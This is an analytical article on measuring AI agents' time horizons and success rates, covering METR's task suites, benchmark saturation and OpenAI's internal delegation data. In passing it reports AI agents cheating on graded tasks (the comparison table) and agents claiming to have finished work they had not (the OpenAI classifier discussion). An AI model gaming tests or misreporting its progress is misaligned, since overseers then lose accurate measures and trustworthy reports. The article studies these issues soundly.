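Longer tasks in METR's suite also tend to need more knowledge, harder reasoning and more guesswork, so the fitted curves can't show whether length itself makes agents fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that length plays a large part, because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps. The study's failed runs partly support this view. Kwa and colleagues found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating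 an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. But o1 failed on harder tasks, and it gave up too early in half of its failed runs.

To settle the question, an experimenter has to make the task itself longer and leave everything else as it was.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried this in four settings: websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. They lengthened tasks either by adding steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as permission checks, or by joining several independent tasks into one.

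In tests of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success held up or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on websites and much later in operating systems and databases. With the robot, however, success fell steeply from the start. The limit depends heavily on the setting, so a single number of steps can't describe how long a task an agent can handle.

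Some of this decline comes from multiplying probabilities. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of five independent tasks has only a 33% chance of completing all five, even if working longer doesn't make it worse at any of them. METR would count these as five short tasks rather than one long one. To show that length lowers success further, an experimenter has to show that the agent gets worse at the individual steps.

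*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes experiments that gave models the knowledge they needed and a complete plan, so they only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. If accuracy per step were constant, small improvements in it would greatly increase the number of steps a model could complete. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.5% right has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, as in Ord's first model.

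In the experiments, though, accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. The amount of text the models had to keep track of explained only part of the decline. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when the record of their earlier steps contained mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering were less affected and could carry out much longer tasks.

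These experiments are the best evidence that length itself can cause failure, since the later steps were no harder than the earlier ones. The failure rate rises during a task here, whereas it falls in Ord's later finding. The two results can both be true because METR's curves combine many tasks of unequal difficulty, which can make the apparent failure rate decline even if an agent's risk of error rises within each task.

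Errors that lead to further errors also break the assumption behind a constant failure rate, which is that earlier errors don't change the chance of failing at the next step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes the general point that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong. If the errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without one. If they come in bursts of ten, a burst begins only about once in a thousand steps, and the chance rises to about 93%. Two agents with the same accuracy per step can therefore have very different horizons, and an evaluator can't calculate a horizon on long tasks from accuracy on short ones.

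## Comparing results across dates and task sets

A time horizon depends on the agent and on the tasks, the grading, the scaffold and the fitted curve. Two horizons show a difference between agents only if the other four factors match. A reader can check six things before comparing two results. Cases from earlier sections show how much a mismatch can matter.

| Check | What a difference did |
|---|---|
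| Same tasks | Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 |
| Same grading | Counting cheating as success instead of failure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270 |
| Same scaffold | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of under an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffolds |
| Same budget | GPT-5.5 ranked last of seven models by time allowed and second by time worked |
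| Same analysis | Removing a penalty from the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% |
| Enough hard tasks left | Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few long tasks that its interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours |

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR revised its task suite and retested 14 of its 33 models, so the two sets of results show how much changing the test can shift a trend when the models stay the same. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Only 102 of the 228 were unchanged from the old suite. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, compared with 6 of the original 14, so most of the task lengths at the upper end of the scale are estimates.

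| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

Older models' horizons were shorter on the new suite and newer models' were longer, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the old suite, its horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's, which is four doublings, or one every 5.2 months. On the new suite, it was 59 times as long, which is almost six doublings, or one every 3.6 months. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. The sets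 of models used for these two estimates mostly overlap but are not identical.

METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite an improvement and accepts that the quantity it is estimating has changed a little. The new doubling time is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. Part of the fall in GPT-4's horizon may mean little, because that horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot.

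The trend since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days on both task suites. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it combined their horizons from the old suite with the other models' horizons from the new one.

Readers can easily mistake a revision like this for news about AI. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* presented much faster estimated progress as the most relevant part of the update for people who follow AI. Its title gives the new rate as tenfold growth a year, compared with the 3.3-fold growth implied by METR's seven-month doubling time. Most of this contrast comes from comparing different periods. The seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019. For models since 2024, the old suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days, which is also about tenfold growth a year.

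Mixing versions also distorts comparisons between individual models. Opus 4.5's horizon on the new version is 2.3 times GPT-5's on the old version, but only 1.5 times GPT-5's on the new one. METR's results page still offers both versions, so a quoted horizon should be labeled with its version.

### Testing old software against new

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, replacing its own Vivaria with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks, METR ran three models in all four combinations of software and task set. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

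| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice between Vivaria and Inspect made almost no difference on the new tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and METR suspects that the scaffold and prompts there suited them slightly better. METR also ran two Claude models on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, but neither model's scores differed significantly between the two systems.

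METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the new tasks and to chance. This explanation fits the results for o3, whose horizon was longer on the new tasks with either software. It fits GPT-4o less well, because changing only the software shortened that model's horizon about as much as changing only the tasks. The two middle columns are needed to tell these cases apart.

### When the hard tasks run out

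Most benchmarks saturate when scores reach a ceiling. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences among them could be noise.

A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation shows up as a wider confidence interval. An agent's successes set a lower bound on its horizon, but only failures on longer tasks can set an upper bound. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. In some of the resampled datasets that METR uses to calculate error bars, few of its failures remain, so the fitted curve declines very slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. As a result, the interval around its 12-hour estimate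 runs from about 5 hours, less than half the estimate, to 66 hours, more than five times the estimate.

Opus 4.6's time horizon, then estimated at 14.5 hours, was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

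On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, less than twice that limit. With a typical slope of 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed in 37% of runs on 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks that such an agent would nearly always fail, which leaves little to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

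Claude Mythos was the last model on the old chart, as Nguyen and Fithian note. An August copy of METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, so a gap in the chart is not evidence of a slowdown. In November, METR added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Comparing a horizon measured with these tasks to an older horizon requires results for both models on the same tasks.

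Errors in the estimated task lengths also stop canceling out near the end of the scale, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone has overestimated. In a note for METR, Barry calculated that 80% of estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true length, and that adjusting for the noise might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though he couldn't rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%. The adjustment made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. If the noise inflates only the newest horizons, it makes progress look faster than it was. A cruder check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

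### A few tasks of one kind

A suite can also have too few tasks of medium length. The forum post *How to game the METR plot*, from late 2025, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, where most of that year's best models had their horizons. Six of these took two to four hours, and most of those were "capture the flag" contests, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text.

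Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in almost 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, but never on tasks of two to four hours. One smooth curve can't match both results. METR's curve passed below the model's actual success rate on tasks of one to two hours and gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. One explanation offered in the post, though only a guess, is that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because of the risk of misuse. The measurement is weak even if that guess is wrong, because this bracket had only six tasks, mostly on one subject, so the result partly measured skill at security contests.

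A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model got no better at other work of the same length. METR had published short descriptions of the tasks, so developers knew which subjects would help. The author doesn't accuse any company of training models just to lengthen their horizons. AI companies have other reasons to make their models better at security and machine learning, and doing so would have the same effect on the horizon.

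Figures from a reader's reply give a rough idea of how much a few tasks are worth. GPT-5 solved 70% of the original suite and Opus 4.5 solved 75%. Five percentage points of 170 tasks is eight or nine tasks, and Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long, so each additional task lengthened it by about 9% on average. (METR gives related tasks less weight, so the value of a particular task varies.)

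The post also argued that METR's curve almost guarantees an exponential trend, but this objection held up less well. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that other curves, including a straight line, also produced an exponential trend. Another reader estimated success separately around each task length, without assuming an overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then became more inclined to think that the choice of curve didn't matter.

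The employee's explanation was that METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across doublings of length, and models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady pace. If a suite has few or no tasks in some range of lengths, the same steady improvement moves a model through that range faster. The significance of a jump from two hours to four therefore depends on how many tasks fall between those lengths and what they involve.

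### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using scores published by others. Many benchmarks report only an overall score, which isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce the reported score. When METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, the estimates were usually within 25% of the original figures and always within a factor of two. The shortcut is less accurate where the true slope is different. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with a steeper slope, it made o4-mini's modestly longer horizon look much longer.

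| Kind of task | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science questions, math contests, programming contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
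| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Agents operating computers were about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. Poor tools may explain some of the lag. OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that poor tools explain the equally short horizons on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read a page's text directly.

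Many of the human times behind these figures are approximate. For one set of contest problems, Kwa estimated the times by working out how a student should divide three hours among 15 questions. Errors in such estimates could shift a horizon considerably, but they are unlikely to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap. The similar growth rates are also less representative than they seem. Benchmark developers may choose subjects in which they expect progress, and METR had few examples of work with short horizons. Self-driving, the one case that didn't come from a benchmark, improved much more slowly.

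On the video benchmarks, length was only weakly related to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. That figure would be weak evidence of the model's ability to do long work, because a question about an hour-long video may take no more steps to answer than a question about a short one. The price of a freelance programming job also did not predict whether o1 could do it, although a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. METR's rule was to exclude a benchmark if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

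*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) measures time horizons separately, on 17 unusual machine-learning problems. Horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. METR's doubling time since 2023 is similar, at about 4.3 months, but the horizons themselves are far apart. GPT-5's is 14.5 hours on WeirdML and 3.6 hours on METR's suite.

The benchmark's author couldn't afford to time people, so the human times are four AI models' guesses of how long a typical researcher would need. The guesses for the same problem sometimes differed more than tenfold. Before seeing them, the author estimated times for three problems, and those estimates were three to eight times shorter than the models'. Shortening all the times to match the author's estimates brought the horizons close to METR's, which the author thinks is probably a coincidence. The doubling time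 changed little, lengthening to 5.7 months. When human times are guesses, only the growth rate is worth comparing with METR's results.

Benchmarks with similar average growth can still differ in when that growth sped up. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures of AI capabilities, mostly in programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on WeirdML. This may be because models work on WeirdML tasks without external tools, and developers have emphasized that skill less in recent training. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed an acceleration.

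### When human time barely predicts success

All these horizons depend on longer tasks being harder. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on a much broader range of work. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations, keeping those for which an AI model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. They wrote up to two examples of each and collected answers from 41 models. People with experience of the job estimated how long each example would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

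Models met that standard 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which reduced the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The same calculation on METR's data gave a fall of 1.08 in log-odds, and the curves METR fits to individual models are steeper, with a typical fall of about 2. Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero in 11 of 22 occupation groups. Computer and mathematical jobs had one of the steeper slopes, but the fall was only 0.29, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference from METR's tasks.

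The difference in slope could have other explanations. The workers' time estimates contain errors, which would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. METR's shortest tasks seem to explain little of it, since leaving them out barely changed METR's slope. The researchers think it more likely that everyday work is less deterministic than finding a bug or implementing a known algorithm.

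The form of the test may matter just as much. Each prompt contained all the relevant information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. A person who takes 20 hours to write a report may spend 18 of them finding documents and talking to colleagues. A model that gets the results of that work in the prompt has a much shorter task. The flat curve is therefore good evidence about written answers to self-contained questions, but weak evidence about whether agents can carry out long jobs from start to finish.

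Using the same data, Mertens and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's. They warn against relying on it because, on a flat curve, a small improvement makes the horizon much longer.

| | METR's suite, since 2023 | Labor-market tasks, mid-2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when human time doubles | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Gain needed to double the horizon, starting from 60% success | 13 points | 2 points |
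| Doubling time | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Gain in log-odds per year | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Progress was faster on the labor-market tasks as measured by doubling times, but success rates at a given task length rose about four times faster on METR's tasks. The slope of 0.08 is also far below the 0.25 that METR required before calculating a horizon. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates at fixed lengths. For tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

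### Comparing growth and comparing level

Growth rates can be compared across more kinds of mismatch than levels can, but not across a change that affects early and late models differently, as the January revision did. Small differences between models mean little even on the same suite. In a note for METR, Kwa writes that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

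| Comparison | Growth | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Models on one version of METR's suite, below 16 hours | Yes, over several doublings | Yes, for large differences |
| METR's old suite against its new one | Yes since 2019; for models since 2023, the two versions' doubling times differ by a fifth | No |
| Models above 16 hours on the January 2026 suite | No | No |
| METR's suite against WeirdML | Roughly | No |
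| METR's suite against computer use | Roughly, from few benchmarks | Only that horizons for computer use were far shorter in early 2025 |
| METR's suite against labor-market tasks | Not by doubling time; compare success rates at a fixed length | No |

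## Reading success rates from a company's own work

A company whose staff use agents all day accumulates records of real tasks without having to write test tasks or time people doing them. OpenAI published success rates from such records twice in 2026, in September and November. Because nobody holds the tasks fixed, the tasks and people's delegation habits change at the same time as the agents.

### From a record to a percentage

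Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down. The agent blames the wrong component, but after the researcher points to a line in a log, it finds the real fault and fixes it. To include this record in a success rate, the company has to decide what type of task it was, how long a person would have taken, whether the agent succeeded, and whether the hint counts as help.

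OpenAI classified tasks by type using Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In September it applied this classification to the tokens that agents produced, so its breakdown shows where agents generate the most text, and tasks that produce little text make up little of it, even if they are very useful.

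The human time for each task is an estimate, because nobody repeats the task to time it. OpenAI groups tasks into ranges, such as two to four hours. An agentic AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI counts only tasks for which it can find a "ground truth outcome", leaving out those whose result remains uncertain.

Whether tasks completed with help count as successes can change the rate as much as any of this. If agents complete 20 of 100 tasks alone and another 25 after a person steps in, the success rate is 45% when the helped tasks count and 20% when they don't.

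### What OpenAI reported in September

OpenAI's September report charts success rates from January to July 2026 but doesn't give the exact figures. The rates generally rose across several groups of tasks, sorted by how long they would take a person. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on harder tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the success rate without intervention was less than half the overall rate for those tasks.

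In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can need human intervention and still meet that definition. But the longest tasks for which the text gives any result are in the four-to-eight-hour range, so the published findings provide little evidence about tasks that take several days.

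OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It explains the method briefly:

| Step | What OpenAI states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tasks | Each charted point has at least 50 sessions and 50 users | The total number of tasks, and how it counts several sessions spent on one task |
| Estimating human time | The estimate stands in for difficulty | How accurate the estimates are, and whether they assume someone who knows the project |
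| Judging success | A classifier decides, and uncertain cases drop out | How often the classifier agrees with people, and how many cases drop out |
| Counting help | Whether a person intervened | What counts as an intervention |

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could skew the published success rate considerably. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The published rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Tasks with clear outcomes also tend to be easy to check, and agents may do better on those.

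Classifier errors distort low success rates most. If agents really complete 13% of a group of tasks and the classifier mistakes one failure in ten for a success, the measured rate will be about 22%. Agents sometimes report finishing work that they haven't, so the classifier could plausibly make this mistake.

The minimum of 50 sessions reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. A 50% success rate based on 50 unrelated sessions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small monthly changes in the charts may be noise.

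How a company counts retries also affects its success rate. If a researcher starts three sessions on the same problem and only the last one works, the success rate is 33% by session and 100% by problem.

### What OpenAI reported in November

The OpenAI report of November 18 gives estimates of how often agents finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) sets out the figures for two ranges:

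| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures can't be added to the September series, because that series could count a task as a success even if a person had helped. The rise is probably too large to be due to chance. If each percentage came from only 50 unrelated sessions, the 23-point rise on the shorter tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points.

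Success rates also vary widely around the averages, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% figure as a weakness in core software engineering. That claim is too broad, because serving a large model efficiently is a specialty, and the figure doesn't measure how agents do on ordinary software.

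OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. The Rundown AI points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

### When the mix of tasks changes

A changing mix can hide progress. Here is an invented company whose agents improve at both short and long tasks between January and July:

| Tasks | Share in January | Success in January | Share in July | Success in July |
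|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| Long | 20% | 20% | 60% | 35% |
| All | 100% | **60%** | 100% | **53%** |

The overall rate falls by seven points because long tasks now make up three times as large a share of the work staff give agents. To remove this effect, an analyst can apply the same shares to both months. Success then rises from 60% to 71% using January's shares, or from 40% to 53% using July's. The gain is slightly larger with July's shares because success improved more on long tasks.

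OpenAI's researchers shifted toward longer and higher-level tasks during 2026, according to the September report. Reporting success rates separately for each range of human time, as OpenAI does, removes most of this shift's effect on the rates, but tasks can still get longer within a range. If the typical task in the two-to-four-hour range lengthened from 2¼ hours to 3¾, the same agent's success rate would fall from 46% to about 35%, assuming success falls with length as steeply as it does on METR's suite.

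The types of task can change too, which could make agents seem to improve when they haven't. For example, researchers might give agents only two types of work, monitoring runs and writing serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. The real mix is much more varied, but OpenAI did find a notable increase in monitoring, measured in tokens, between January and August. A table of success rates by both type and length, with the number of tasks in each cell, would let readers check how much of the rise came from such shifts.

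### Turning the rise into doublings

It is tempting to convert OpenAI's percentages into a time horizon so that they can sit beside METR's. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the gain in log-odds is

ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.23/0.77) = −0.16 + 1.21 = 1.05.

On METR's suite, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. Dividing 1.05 by 0.6 gives roughly 1.7 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months. That is close to METR's figure for models released since 2023.

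There is a precedent for this shortcut. *How to game the METR plot* recovered METR's exponential trend from models' overall success rates, the lengths of the tasks and an assumed slope of 0.7. But every model there faced the same suite. For the calculation to mean anything with OpenAI's records, several things must have stayed the same from March to October:

- the slope, which must also be close to 0.6 on this kind of work
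- the difficulty of the delegated tasks, compared with others of the same estimated length
- the method of estimating human time
- the standard for success, including which cases were too uncertain to count
- how readily researchers stepped in

The slope matters because we divide the gain in success rate by it to get the number of doublings. The slope was only 0.08 on the written labor-market tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, so the same gain would come to 13 doublings, an absurd amount of progress for seven months.

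OpenAI's longer tasks give a rough estimate of the slope. Tasks of four to eight hours are twice as long as tasks of two to four hours, so the difference in log-odds of success between the two ranges is an estimate of the slope per doubling. It was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. Both are fairly near 0.6, which is some evidence that length matters about as much in this work as on METR's suite.

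The fall from 0.69 to 0.46 could be noise. If it is real, the number of doublings depends on where we measure. With a fixed slope of 0.6, the longer tasks imply 2.1 doublings instead of 1.7. If we draw a separate line through each month's two results, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, or 1.4 doublings. The doubling time is then between 3.3 and 5 months, before allowing for changes in the tasks or in how people used the agents.

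### What people choose to delegate

Researchers delegate tasks they expect agents to complete, so the delegated tasks aren't a random sample of their work. Researchers also get better at predicting which tasks will succeed. Someone whose agent has failed three times at a certain kind of job will probably stop delegating it, and each job withheld this way raises the success rate.

Users also learn to write better requests. An experienced user names the relevant files, explains what a good result looks like and warns the agent about known traps. OpenAI's staff had much to learn during this period. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was still their default AI tool for the first few months after the public release of Codex, the company's coding agent. Gains from this learning should count towards an estimate of how much work agents now finish, but not towards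 an estimate of how much the models have improved.

Other changes push the success rate down. As people come to trust agents, they delegate work they would previously have done themselves. The Rundown AI reports that by October, OpenAI's researchers were running agents for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per person per day, an elevenfold increase. Expanding use that much is hard if researchers delegate only the most promising tasks, so the agents may have improved more than the success rates indicate.

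The number of agents each person runs could also affect the count of unaided successes. More than two-thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Someone watching a single agent may interrupt it to save a few minutes, even when it would have succeeded alone, but with four agents they have less time to interrupt, so more successes will count as unaided. Some runs would also fail for lack of a timely hint, but under the November measure they would not have counted as successes even with the hint.

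The percentages don't show these effects or which of them are larger. A company could find out by saving the starting files and instructions for a random sample of October's tasks, then running both March's agent and October's agent on them without help. The tasks and wording would be identical, so any difference in success would come from the agents. Doing the same with March's tasks would show whether the answer depends on which month's work the company uses. This would cost more than reading old records, and some tasks would be hard to recreate because they involved live systems.

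Another way to reduce the problem is to count all the work, including what people keep for themselves. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise. Keeping hard tasks from Claude can't raise this share. However, the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, and it depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

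### Company records against benchmark horizons

The success rates in these records are far lower than one would expect from METR's horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated 80% horizons from the internal figures of OpenAI and Google. He then used the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate the horizons METR would have measured. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam concludes that popular charts of AI progress badly overstate what agents can do in real research.

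In another comparison, Naam puts the best models' METR-style horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. This looks plausible, since extending a line through OpenAI's two October results gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it may come from differences in how task length is measured. METR measures how long a task takes skilled people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long its own researchers would need, a task it records as 12 minutes could take an hour or more by METR's measure.

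Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in somebody else's system, or to get a result from an idea that doesn't work. METR's suite should contain few such tasks, because somebody has completed each of the original ones. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, the measured 80% horizon would then be about a fifth of what it would be on possible tasks alone.

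The benchmark figure is also uncertain. Naam inferred the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from other benchmarks, and it is close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's January 2026 suite. The ratio of 133 therefore combines a real difference between tidy and messy work with a possible mismatch in human time, a ceiling on achievable success, and an extrapolation.

Naam's other main finding is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. This finding depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The lines through OpenAI's March and October results show the 80% horizon rising by about a quarter, from about 13 minutes to 16, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Both 80% figures are rough because they lie well outside the two ranges used to draw the lines. But a fixed share of impossible tasks would produce the same pattern, because it limits success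 on short tasks, where agents are already near the highest rate possible, much more than on long ones.

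## Measuring work that only people can judge

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and METR's time horizons come from tasks that a program scores. Much of the work companies would like to delegate fits neither description. A person has to judge whether a research plan is worth funding or whether a report leads with the right finding, and may not learn for months whether the judgment was right. If this work depends on the same skills as work that can be checked, progress on one should carry over to the other. Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that agents are also improving at work that people have to judge, but they started at a lower level than on checkable work, and nobody has established the rate of improvement.

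### Why checkable work may improve faster

AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

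Part of the difficulty is the time grading takes. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. If a program takes a minute to grade an attempt, fifty computers can grade all 16,000 in under six hours. An expert who needs half an hour per attempt would take 8,000 hours, or about four working years. Experts also disagree with each other, so some of the rewards would go to the wrong attempts. And if the real test of a decision is whether a project succeeds a year later, the reward arrives after the company has replaced the model. A company can use another model as the grader, but the trained model learns to produce work that the grader scores highly, including where the grader is wrong.

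Training on checkable tasks could still help with tasks that only people can judge. An agent that learns to plan, keep notes and look for its own errors while fixing software can do the same while writing a research report. People disagree about how far such habits carry over. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, Anthropic's benchmark of research judgment, one of the benchmark's developers doubted that gains on one hard-to-check research benchmark would readily carry over to others, arguing that models would already be much stronger if they did.

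Training, as well as checkability, may explain agents' strengths. The forum post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's speculation about why agents do better on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, than on METR's own suite. METR suggested this might be because MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that a program can check, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. If training is the reason, agents could catch up on work that people must judge once companies find a way to train for it. A dependence on having a precise specification would be harder to fix, because most of that work doesn't come with one.

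The post used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various properties, then looked for the properties that made tasks hard for agents. No simple, measurable property described the agents' strengths well. This is only weak evidence that checkability is unimportant, because a program scores every task in the collections it studied. The tasks therefore vary too little in checkability to show what happens without automatic checking.

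### METR's November update

METR increasingly assessed the two kinds of work separately during 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

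METR (2026) then described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one checkable task, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

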